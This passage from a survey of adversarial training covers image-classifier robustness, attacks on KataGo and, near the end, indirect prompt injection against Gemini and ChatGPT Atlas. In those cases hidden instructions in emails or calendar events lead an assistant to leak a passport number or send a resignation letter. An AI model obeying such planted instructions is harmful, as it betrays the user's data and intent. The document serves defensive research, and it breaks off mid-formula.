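The bandit's lead over random choice on CIFAR-10 is about the size of the variation between runs. The bandit did better on SVHN, and when Wang and colleagues removed the part of the reward that tracks other attacks, accuracy there fell to 55.77%. Still, nearly all of the improvement came from training on the wider list of attacks, however the attacks were chosen. Another method, which ran all the attacks and adjusted conflicting updates, scored slightly higher than the bandit on CIFAR-10 (52.07%) but took 20 times as long.

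These are averages. Worst-of-several accuracy over all 21 attacks must be lower, and could be much lower.

### Attacks that mix two kinds of change

An attacker can wear adversarial glasses and a hat sticker at the same time. Worst-of-several accuracy doesn't cover this, because it lets the attacker choose a different attack for each picture but not combine two in the same picture.

Tramèr and Boneh tested their max-trained models against mixed attacks, in which the percentages used of each attack's limit add up to 100%. The attacker could use 30% of the noise limit and 70% of the rotation limit, for example, or any other split.

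| Pictures and attacks | Accuracy when the attacker picks one | Accuracy when the attacker may mix |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ℓ∞ and rotations | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing two kinds of noise gave the attacker little advantage over using the stronger kind alone, and for a linear classifier it provably gives none, because the drop in score is proportional to the noise budget. If the full ℓ∞ attack lowers a score by 0.9 and the full ℓ1 attack lowers it by 0.7, half of each lowers it by 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.8, which is less than the 0.9 from ℓ∞ alone.

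Rotations don't follow this proportion. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, a rotation lets the attacker swap the strong feature with whichever of N random values does the most harm. The largest of 49 random values is on average about 2.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 24 is about 1.95. Halving the rotation budget therefore reduces the effect by only about an eighth, and the attacker can still use half of the noise budget.

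Suppose a picture scores 1.0, the full noise attack lowers the score by 0.9, and the full rotation lowers it by 0.8. Neither attack alone flips the answer. But half of the noise (0.45) and half of the rotation (about 0.7) together lower the score by about 1.15, and the answer flips.

The measured drops may understate the danger. The researchers tried random rotations for the mixed attack instead of searching the full grid, so they could have missed worse combinations. Their attacker also had to split one budget between the two changes, while a real attacker might be able to add a second change without weakening the first, such as by wearing a hat as well as glasses.

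An engineer could add known mixtures of attacks to the training list, but ten attacks make 45 pairs, not counting mixtures of three or the ways to divide the budget within each mixture.

### Preparing for attacks that are not on the list

Another approach is to train against one very broad set of changes instead of a list of attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues (2021) proposed perceptual adversarial training, which limits how different the altered picture looks but not how the attacker alters it. They estimated this difference with LPIPS, a distance that compares two pictures by the numbers they produce inside a neural network and only approximates human judgement. A small warp or a change of colour can be large measured pixel by pixel but small by this distance, so the permitted set contains many kinds of change.

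Dai and colleagues (2022) proposed variation regularisation, which adds a penalty to training on a known attack. For each picture, the program looks for the two permitted alterations that differ most in the network's internal features, and training reduces that difference. They hoped that features which stay stable under the known attack would also stay stable under an unknown one.

Croce and Hein tested perceptual training and their own method on eight attacks that neither had used in training. Five came from a benchmark of unforeseen attacks that Kang and colleagues started in 2019 and Kaufmann and colleagues later extended. The other three changed a few scattered pixels, a small patch, or a frame around the edge of the picture. The fog and snow in this test are adversarial, meaning that the attacker computes the most harmful pattern.

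| CIFAR-10 model | Clean | Patch | Fog | Snow | Elastic | JPEG | Average of eight | Worst of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 94.4% | 8.1% | 47.3% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Trained on ℓ∞ noise | 81.9% | 21.6% | 36.0% | 35.9% | 59.4% | 5.1% | 30.5% | 2.0% |
| Trained on ℓ1 noise | 83.5% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 20.6% | 53.3% | 25.5% | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| Perceptual training | 82.6% | 37.9% | 53.5% | 25.6% | 53.5% | 13.7% | 33.9% | 8.0% |
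| Trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise | 79.1% | 37.7% | 34.8% | 33.4% | 58.6% | 38.7% | 40.4% | 15.9% |

Training on two norms gave the best average score, and its worst-of-eight score was nearly twice the highest from any model trained on one norm. It also beat perceptual training, which researchers had designed for unseen attacks. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the perceptually trained model was a different type of network from the others.

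The exception is adversarial fog, where training on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy from 47.3% to 34.8%. Training on both therefore didn't remove the harm that noise training does against fog. Perceptual training raised accuracy there to 53.5%. On image corruptions not chosen by an attacker, training on both norms made almost no difference (71.3%, compared with 71.6% for a model with no adversarial training), while training on ℓ2 noise alone raised accuracy to 79.2%.

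Jiang and Singh ran a similar test with six unseen attacks. Their own method scored highest, with a worst-of-six accuracy of 26.1%. A model trained on ℓ∞ noise scored 19.1%, although the model trained that way in Croce and Hein's test scored 2.0%. The two tests used different lists of attacks, so a score for "unseen attacks" means little without the list. Jiang and Singh also tried a model built to handle natural corruptions. It classified 91.1% of ordinarily corrupted pictures correctly, by far the best result, but its worst-of-six accuracy was 0.0%.

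MultiRobustBench, a benchmark from 2023, tests each attack at several strengths. Its main score compares a model's accuracy under each attack with what a defence specialised in that attack can achieve, then averages the results. In the figures Wang and colleagues collected, a perceptually trained network scored 58.5%, slightly above their bandit method on the same type of network (57.2%), but needed nearly five times as much computation. On a smaller network, the bandit method, trained on 21 attacks, scored 51.9%, and Croce and Hein's method, trained on two norms, scored 52.2%, so training on the 21 attacks brought no advantage on this benchmark.

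### Whether a longer list closes the gap

Wang and colleagues recommend training on a broader variety of attacks to improve robustness in general, and Jiang and Singh say resistance to several norms is the key to resisting other kinds of attack. But Maini and colleagues saw no principled reason why a defence should work beyond the attacks it was trained on, and they tested their models on changes they had not trained on only out of interest.

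The evidence suggests that training on several attacks improves average robustness to unseen ones. Every model in Croce and Hein's test that trained on several norms had higher average accuracy over the eight unseen attacks than any model that trained on one. There is also a principled reason, of the kind Maini and colleagues found missing, to expect resistance to attacks that lie between the trained ones. ℓ2 noise lies between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise, and networks trained on those two also resisted ℓ2 noise. Training on rectangles that can land anywhere on a face may protect against adversarial glasses for a similar reason, since the rectangles cover many of the same pixels.

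No such argument covers fog or a kaleidoscope effect, which are not blends of two kinds of noise. When Wang and colleagues added attacks to their training list a few at a time, resistance to some groups of attacks, including the one with the kaleidoscope, improved clearly once those attacks were on the list. Resistance to ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise fell slightly as the list grew. An engineer who keeps adding attacks therefore loses a little of the earlier protection with each one, and also uses more computing time.

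The worst-of-several score can also only fall or stay the same when a tester adds an attack. The best model in Croce and Hein's test still failed on 84% of pictures when the attacker could choose among eight unfamiliar attacks. The higher average helps against bad weather or a careless forger. If an opponent studies the system and chooses the attack that works best, wider training has so far made that attack somewhat less effective, but it is still easy to find.

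## What adversarial training costs and where it stops

Adversarial training works best when the attacker uses the same type of perturbation and the same size limit as the defender used in training. Even then, the retrained classifier makes many mistakes under attack, and it usually gets fewer ordinary pictures right than it would have without the training.

### The best scores so far

Researchers usually compare defences by testing them with AutoAttack under an ℓ∞ noise limit, typically 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

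A 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a higher score with a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts a picture into patches and compares them with one another. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the leaderboard's best entry as of July 2026, but *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a much higher score for a transformer with a billion weights. These two transformer scores appear to be the highest published for their datasets.

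| Pictures and limit | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8 | Top of the leaderboard, mid-2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 8 | Vision transformer, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, up to 4 | Top of the leaderboard, July 2026 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, up to 4 | Billion-weight transformer, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The network that Mądry and colleagues introduced in 2017 scores 44.04% on the same CIFAR-10 test, so classifiers have improved a lot. But the best one still fails on a quarter of the pictures, even though it has only ten classes to choose from and was trained on this attack.

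Stronger attacks can also lower top scores. On CIFAR-10, they reduced the score of MeanSparse, an add-on for robust networks, from 75.28% to 73.10%. The leading ImageNet entry uses the same add-on, so its score of 62.12% may also be too high.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel looked up that accuracy for networks on the leaderboard. Where an exact match was available, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (41 networks), 8.5 on ImageNet (30 networks) and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (10 networks). The drop on CIFAR-10 ranged from 2.2 to 15.8 points. One ImageNet network did 0.4 points better than its ordinary counterpart, perhaps because Bunzel took the ordinary figures from the original training recipes, which researchers have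 since improved.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proved that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable for certain data. Their artificial task, which Tramèr and Boneh later adapted, has one strong feature that matches the class with probability p (say 95%) and many weak features that an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse.

On 1 clean input in 20, the strong feature indicates the wrong class. A classifier can score above 95% on clean data only by trusting the weak features on some of these inputs. But the attack makes the other 19 inputs look the same, with the strong feature indicating one class and the weak features the other, and here the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so trusting the weak features gains at most 1 input for every 19 it loses under attack. This gives

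robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error,

where p/(1 − p) is 19 in this example. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore gets at most 19% of attacked inputs right.

### TRADES

A picture that a classifier gets wrong under attack was either wrong already or was right until the attack. For the network at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the first group is 6.32% of the pictures and the second is 19.97%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave each group its own term in the training objective, which they called TRADES:

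min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. In the second, p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the clean picture, and p(x + δ) is the list for the attacked version. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two lists differ and is zero if they are the same. The second term penalises only a change of answer, so it doesn't use the correct label. The weight β sets how much a change of answer matters compared with a wrong answer on a clean picture.

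For example, suppose there are two classes. One classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean picture and 0.3 under attack, while another gives it 0.6 both times. The first has a clean loss of 0.11 and a divergence of 0.79. The second has a clean loss of 0.51 and no divergence. With β = 0.2, the first has the lower total (0.26 against 0.51), so training favours it even though the attack fools it. With β = 2, the first classifier's total rises to 1.69 while the second's stays at 0.51, so training favours the second.

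Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a small CIFAR-10 network with each of these weights. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 2 lowered clean accuracy from 91.49% to 81.92% and raised robust accuracy from 3.31% to 41.50%.

A higher weight does not always increase robustness. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 on a transformer with far more training data, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07% and robust accuracy fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%. The best robust accuracy, 71.31%, came at β = 3.

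### Whether the two goals must conflict

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image data need not behave like the artificial task. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between pictures of different classes in several standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, even the closest such pairs are about 54 apart on the 255-point scale, while an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 could make two pictures identical only if they were within 16 of each other.

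A classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy on these pictures must therefore exist. One example gives every input the class of the nearest picture in the whole dataset, including the test pictures. An attacked picture is at most 8 from its original and at least 46 from any picture of another class, so this classifier would always return the original label. It is useless in practice because it needs the test labels in advance, but it shows that the dataset itself doesn't force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

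Yang and colleagues blamed the training methods instead. A good classifier's output should change slowly around each picture, including pictures it hasn't seen. Some methods didn't make the output change slowly enough, and those that did had a large gap between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout narrowed the gap.

The proof and the measurements are compatible because the proof covers only data in which the attacker can reverse the most useful clues for clean accuracy. Nobody has shown how much of the loss on photographs comes from clues of this kind. Current methods still leave room to improve both clean and robust accuracy. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines ordinary and adversarial training, raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by 0.92 points. The transformers in the table of best scores beat the leaderboard entries on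 both measures.

### Why robustness needs more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used an artificial task to show that a classifier may need few examples to be accurate but many to be robust. In an illustrative version, each input has a million features. Each feature has a mean of +1 or −1 in the first class and the opposite mean in the second, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. A simple learner reverses the signs of its examples from the second class, averages each feature over all its examples, and uses that average as the feature's weight.

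When a classifier is trained on a single example, its weights are mostly noise, but their errors nearly cancel over a million features. A new input scores about 1,000,000 in favour of the correct class, give or take 100,000, so the classifier is almost never wrong. An attacker can stop the errors from cancelling by changing every feature by 0.5 in whichever direction lowers that score. Because of the noise, the weights average about 8 in size, so the attack lowers the score by 0.5 × 8 × 1,000,000 = 4,000,000 and always succeeds.

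With 25 examples, much of the noise averages out. The average weight is about 1.8 in size, the attack lowers the score by only 900,000, and the answer almost always stays correct. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method needs the extra examples in tasks of this kind. The number needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

Training for longer on the same pictures doesn't make up for having too few of them. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks partway through PGD training and then declines, even while accuracy on attacked training pictures keeps rising. This decline, called robust overfitting, is gradual and happens with strong attacks, unlike catastrophic overfitting.

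Stopping training at the peak worked about as well as most of the more elaborate training methods of the time. On RobustBench, Rice and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 53.42%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network, which is half as wide. Of the other remedies that Rice and colleagues tried, only extra unlabelled pictures improved on early stopping, and only when combined with it.

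### What synthetic pictures changed

Image generators have since provided millions of extra training pictures. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, can train on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and then generate any number of new ones for each class. Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of generated pictures in a transformer's training data, drawing on a set of 50 million, and tested the transformer with 40-step PGD.

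| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| All | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Generated pictures raised both scores by about 17 points without any new photographs. Transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so other networks may gain less. On RobustBench, training with Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss gives 85.31% clean accuracy and 57.09% robust accuracy without generated pictures, and 92.16% and 67.73% with 20 million of them and a slightly shallower network. A shortage of training data therefore caused much of the apparent conflict between clean and robust accuracy.

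### Scaling up, and a predicted ceiling

If more pictures help this much, an engineer might hope to solve the problem with enough pictures and a large enough network. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted a formula to the loss on test pictures:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

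N is the number of weights, D is the number of pictures, and the fit determines the other values. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. The researchers also let B and E depend on how realistic the generated pictures were.

According to the formula, the size of the network and the number of pictures should increase at about the same rate, so the previous record holder was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the old record holder, which had 267 million weights. The network now at the top of the leaderboard used more computation.

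The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record network used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024.

This is a very long extrapolation from one family of networks and one way of training them. The 2025 transformer shows that a different design can do better, though it beat the record by only 1.3 points. Better training attacks might also help. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that training programs usually attack each picture separately, which can move two pictures further in total than if they had swapped destinations. When distance counts against the attacker, this makes the attack weaker than it could be.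 Their methods, which coordinate the changes across pictures, did better than standard adversarial training in their experiments, though the researchers were not trying to set a record.

The gains from scaling have shown no sign of levelling off on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues found that the amount of data limited how much a bigger network helped. With about 1.3 million training pictures, moving from a large transformer to a huge one raised accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 54.7% to 54.9%. With ten times as many pictures and longer training, the same change raised it from 58.3% to 60.5%. With more than a billion pictures from the web, the huge network reached 68.2%.

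To keep the computation manageable, they did most of the training on shrunken images with one- or two-step attacks, then finished with a short period on larger images with three-step attacks. Their best network took about 12 times as much computation as the previous record holder. They estimate that it would have taken about 250 times as much without these shortcuts.

Scale also improved resistance to attacks not used in training. The best network trained only on ℓ∞ noise, but its accuracy was 70.4% under ℓ2 noise and 46.7% under ℓ1 noise, compared with 56.2% and 33.8% for the best earlier ℓ∞-trained network. Both attacks still use faint noise, and the tests did not include stickers or rotations.

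### Comparing robust networks with people

A ceiling of 90% would matter less if people had the same ceiling. Three members of Bartoldson's team labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the record network got wrong. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. On the same assumption, the language model GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

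The researchers judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the labeled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack seems to have turned the picture into one of a different object. Without the 727 pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%.

The match between the two 90% figures may be partly luck, since one comes from three people and the other from a long extrapolation. But the pictures show a gap in the argument from distances. CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes are at least 54 apart, yet a change of 8 can make a person see a horse as something else. The perfectly robust classifier that Yang and colleagues described would still label it a horse. Early results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training also create such pictures, in which case training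 teaches the network some wrong labels.

Robust networks also disagree with people on pictures without adversarial noise. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures for testing four highly robust ImageNet networks. They made each picture so that two of the networks favoured different answers, such as lion and golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two answers.

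Each network matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority answer of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The networks' low scores are partly a result of the design. Whenever two networks give opposite answers, exactly one of them matches a person's choice, so their average on those pictures has to be 50%. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a better test. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between one person and another. Training against noise therefore left a clear difference between these networks' answers and people's, even though the networks are among the most robust available.

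### Attacks stronger or weaker than expected

All these scores assume that the defender guessed the attack's strength correctly. Hou and Liu trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 at five limits and tested each version at all five, using 20-step PGD. The last row shows a network they designed for the whole range.

| Limit in training | No attack | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
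| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| Whole range, one network | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |

Training against too weak an attack reduces accuracy more than training against too strong an attack. Under an attack of 8, a network trained at a limit of 1 has less than half the accuracy of one trained at 8. The network trained at 8 does reasonably well against weaker attacks, but its accuracy is 9 points lower than that of the network trained at 1 on clean pictures and 6.5 points lower under attacks of 1. An operator who faces few attacks would still have this lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

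The network in the last row takes the attack's strength as an extra input. A small added module converts this number into a scaling factor and an offset for each channel of the network's internal features, so the same weights can behave differently at each strength. During training, the program picks a random strength for each attack and gives the module the same number. It picks zero, meaning no attack, more often than any other value. The module adds only 4.6% to the number of weights.

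On CIFAR-10, the method beats separate networks trained for each attack strength, except on clean pictures, where ordinary training is 1.2 points better. It works less well on harder data. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has small pictures in 200 classes, a wider version classified 21.82% of pictures correctly under attacks of up to 8, while a network trained only at that strength got 39.61%. Hou and Liu's claim that the method matches or beats a full set of specialised networks therefore doesn't always hold.

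In practice, an operator also has to set the network for the strength of the attack, which an attacker won't disclose. Hou and Liu report that their network still does well when the setting is wrong. But the scores in the last row come from different settings, so an operator who chooses one in advance can't count on getting all of them.

### Attacks that transfer to other models

Adversarial training can also cause problems for other people's classifiers, which black-box attackers often target through a substitute model. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested whether adversarially trained models make better substitutes.

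They computed attacks on four types of small network, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and tried them on eight larger networks, also in both versions. The attack method was designed to transfer well between different types of network, and could change each pixel of an ImageNet picture by up to 16. The table shows the larger networks' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked pictures, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

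| Attack computed on | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained networks made better substitutes against both kinds of target, but the difference was much larger when the target was also adversarially trained, with accuracy falling from 48.09% to 13.16%. The effect appeared for convolutional networks, for transformers, and for attacks that transferred between the two. A change of 16 is four times the usual ImageNet limit, so attacks that make smaller changes would probably do less damage.

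Mądry and colleagues' 2017 results on CIFAR-10 had already suggested this. Attacks generated on a second adversarially trained copy of their network lowered its accuracy far more than attacks generated on an ordinarily trained copy.

Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that adversarial training protects well against attacks that exploit one network's quirks. An attack on a network without such quirks has to change real patterns in the data, which other networks probably use too. People may also use these patterns. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on other networks.

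Anyone who publishes the weights of a robust classifier gives attackers a better substitute model for crafting attacks on other robust classifiers, including those whose weights are secret.

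## Repairing working systems attack by attack

Most of the retraining experiments so far stop after one round, in which researchers train a classifier, attack it and report the score. Attackers of a working system can study each repair and try again. The fullest record of this repeated attack and repair comes from the board game Go.

Unlike a classifier, a Go program chooses moves instead of labels. An attacker can change its input only by placing stones, as any opponent would. The attack is therefore a way of playing that makes the program blunder, and it succeeds if the attacker wins the game.

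### Rings of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest openly available program when researchers began to attack it, learned by playing against itself and plays much better than human professionals. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program then looks ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move, and recent versions are superhuman with about 64 visits or more.

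Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking network by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while it was behind on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and that attacker lost all 1,000 games.

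When they repeated the attack against the version with this rule, the new attacker found a different weakness. The attacker leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. An amateur would avoid the loss by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

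This "cyclic" attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time.

### KataGo's repairs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack under way. They later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. They left the other practice games unchanged to preserve KataGo's normal strength.

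Retraining KataGo largely stopped the original attacker. Against a network from May 2023, the attacker won 119 of 2,050 games when KataGo used no search and none of 50 when it used 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against retrained networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings of stones.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked two later versions of KataGo. The table's last column compares the total computing used to train the attacker with the total used for KataGo.

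| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
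| May 2024 | Third retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Third retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In February 2024, the developer added to KataGo's training positions from both attackers that had beaten the December network. The May network still lost to another cyclic attacker, whose rings were larger and more oblong. The attackers trained for different lengths of time and on different schedules, so the rise in their win rate from 47% to 75% doesn't show that the repairs made KataGo weaker.

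The third retrained attacker started from the May 2023 attacker and needed only about 290 more GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day). KataGo had trained for about 8,000 GPU-days since December, although most of that was ordinary play.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. This lets one of the attacker's dead groups come back to life. More search protects KataGo better from this attack than from cyclic attacks, which involve rings of stones. Positions with rings would have taught it little about this mistake, so training on one attack appears to have left another open, as it often does with image classifiers.

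### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A few tenths of a percent of practice games is a small dose, and hand-written positions cover only what people have thought of. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran a more intensive version, starting from the June 2022 network and the original attacker:

1. Train the defender, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stops improving.
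2. Train the attacker against the new defender, until it wins most games or uses up its computing budget.
3. Repeat, for nine rounds in all.

Each defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it stayed resistant to the earlier ones. But the ninth attacker won 59% of games against the ninth defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

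The researchers also trained two new attackers from outside the nine rounds. At 512 visits, the first won 81% of games against the final defender, using 5% of the compute used to train that defender, and the second won 91%, using 9%. Both had learned to capture rings. They did badly when the defender searched more, and the first won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The nine rounds therefore made the defender harder to beat at high search, but not at 512 visits, which is already enough for superhuman play.

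The attackers' rings differed in size, position and what lay inside them. People find these differences slight and can defend against all the rings in the same way, but the networks seem to have learned each variety separately. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, to test whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. A cyclic attacker beat the new program in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

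Tseng and colleagues argue that Go has no inherent conflict between playing well and resisting attacks. Still, the June 2022 network, which had no defence against rings, beat the final defender in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, so nine rounds of repair had apparently weakened the defender's ordinary play somewhat.

They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, since defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. Finding the attacks is harder, and took 18 times as much computing as training against them.

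### Instructions hidden in emails and web pages

Developers of language-model assistants are in a similar contest with attackers. An assistant that reads a user's email or browses the web may come across instructions that an attacker has hidden there. If it follows them, it may send the attacker private information instead of doing what the user asked. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. To defend against it, developers train the model on documents that contain such instructions, paired with the responses it should have given.

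*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google used automated attacks to produce thousands of hidden instructions that worked against Gemini, placed them in varied conversations, and trained the model to ignore them and carry on with the user's task. The resulting model was Gemini 2.5.

The first test used 1,799 prompts with old attacks, made against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The second test used fresh attacks, computed against each model with three methods. TAP and Actor-Critic produce attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search produces random-looking text. An attack counted as successful if it made the model send out a passport number from earlier in the conversation.

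| Where the instruction was hidden | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar event | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar event | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar event | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate of fresh attacks fell from 89% to 42%, a much smaller improvement than results on the old attacks had suggested. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Protection against random-looking text carried over completely to the calendar tool, but protection against TAP barely did.

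The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the retraining, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability may have made attacks in ordinary language more effective, since a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's instructions. They trained and tested with the same attack methods, so their results don't show how well the retraining protects against others. They found no noticeable loss of general ability, whereas retraining image classifiers often lowers their accuracy on clean images.

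Old attacks are sometimes a stronger test than fresh ones, so a tester needs to run both. Shi and colleagues also tried eight defences that work without retraining, such as filters and added warnings, against the same three attack methods. Fresh attacks did at least as well as old ones in 16 of the 24 combinations. Old attacks did better in the other eight, probably because the defence made it hard to search for new ones, much as gradient masking does.

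OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a faster cycle for an agent that clicks and types in a user's browser. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. This attacker drafts a hidden instruction, runs a simulation of how the agent would react, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the draft. When it finds a new kind of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and sends users the new version. In one example, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for.

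OpenAI's attacker can read reasoning that the company hides from outsiders, which should help it find weaknesses first. KataGo's attackers had no such advantage, since anyone can download KataGo. OpenAI's account doesn't include success rates from before and after retraining, so readers can't judge how much each cycle achieves. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem.

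### Adding new defences without losing old ones

Each new repair can also undo earlier ones. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tried to prevent this in image classifiers. Their method trains a network on one known attack and then, whenever someone discovers a new attack, trains it briefly on that too. In both stages it adds a penalty to the training loss:

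λ · max over x′ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

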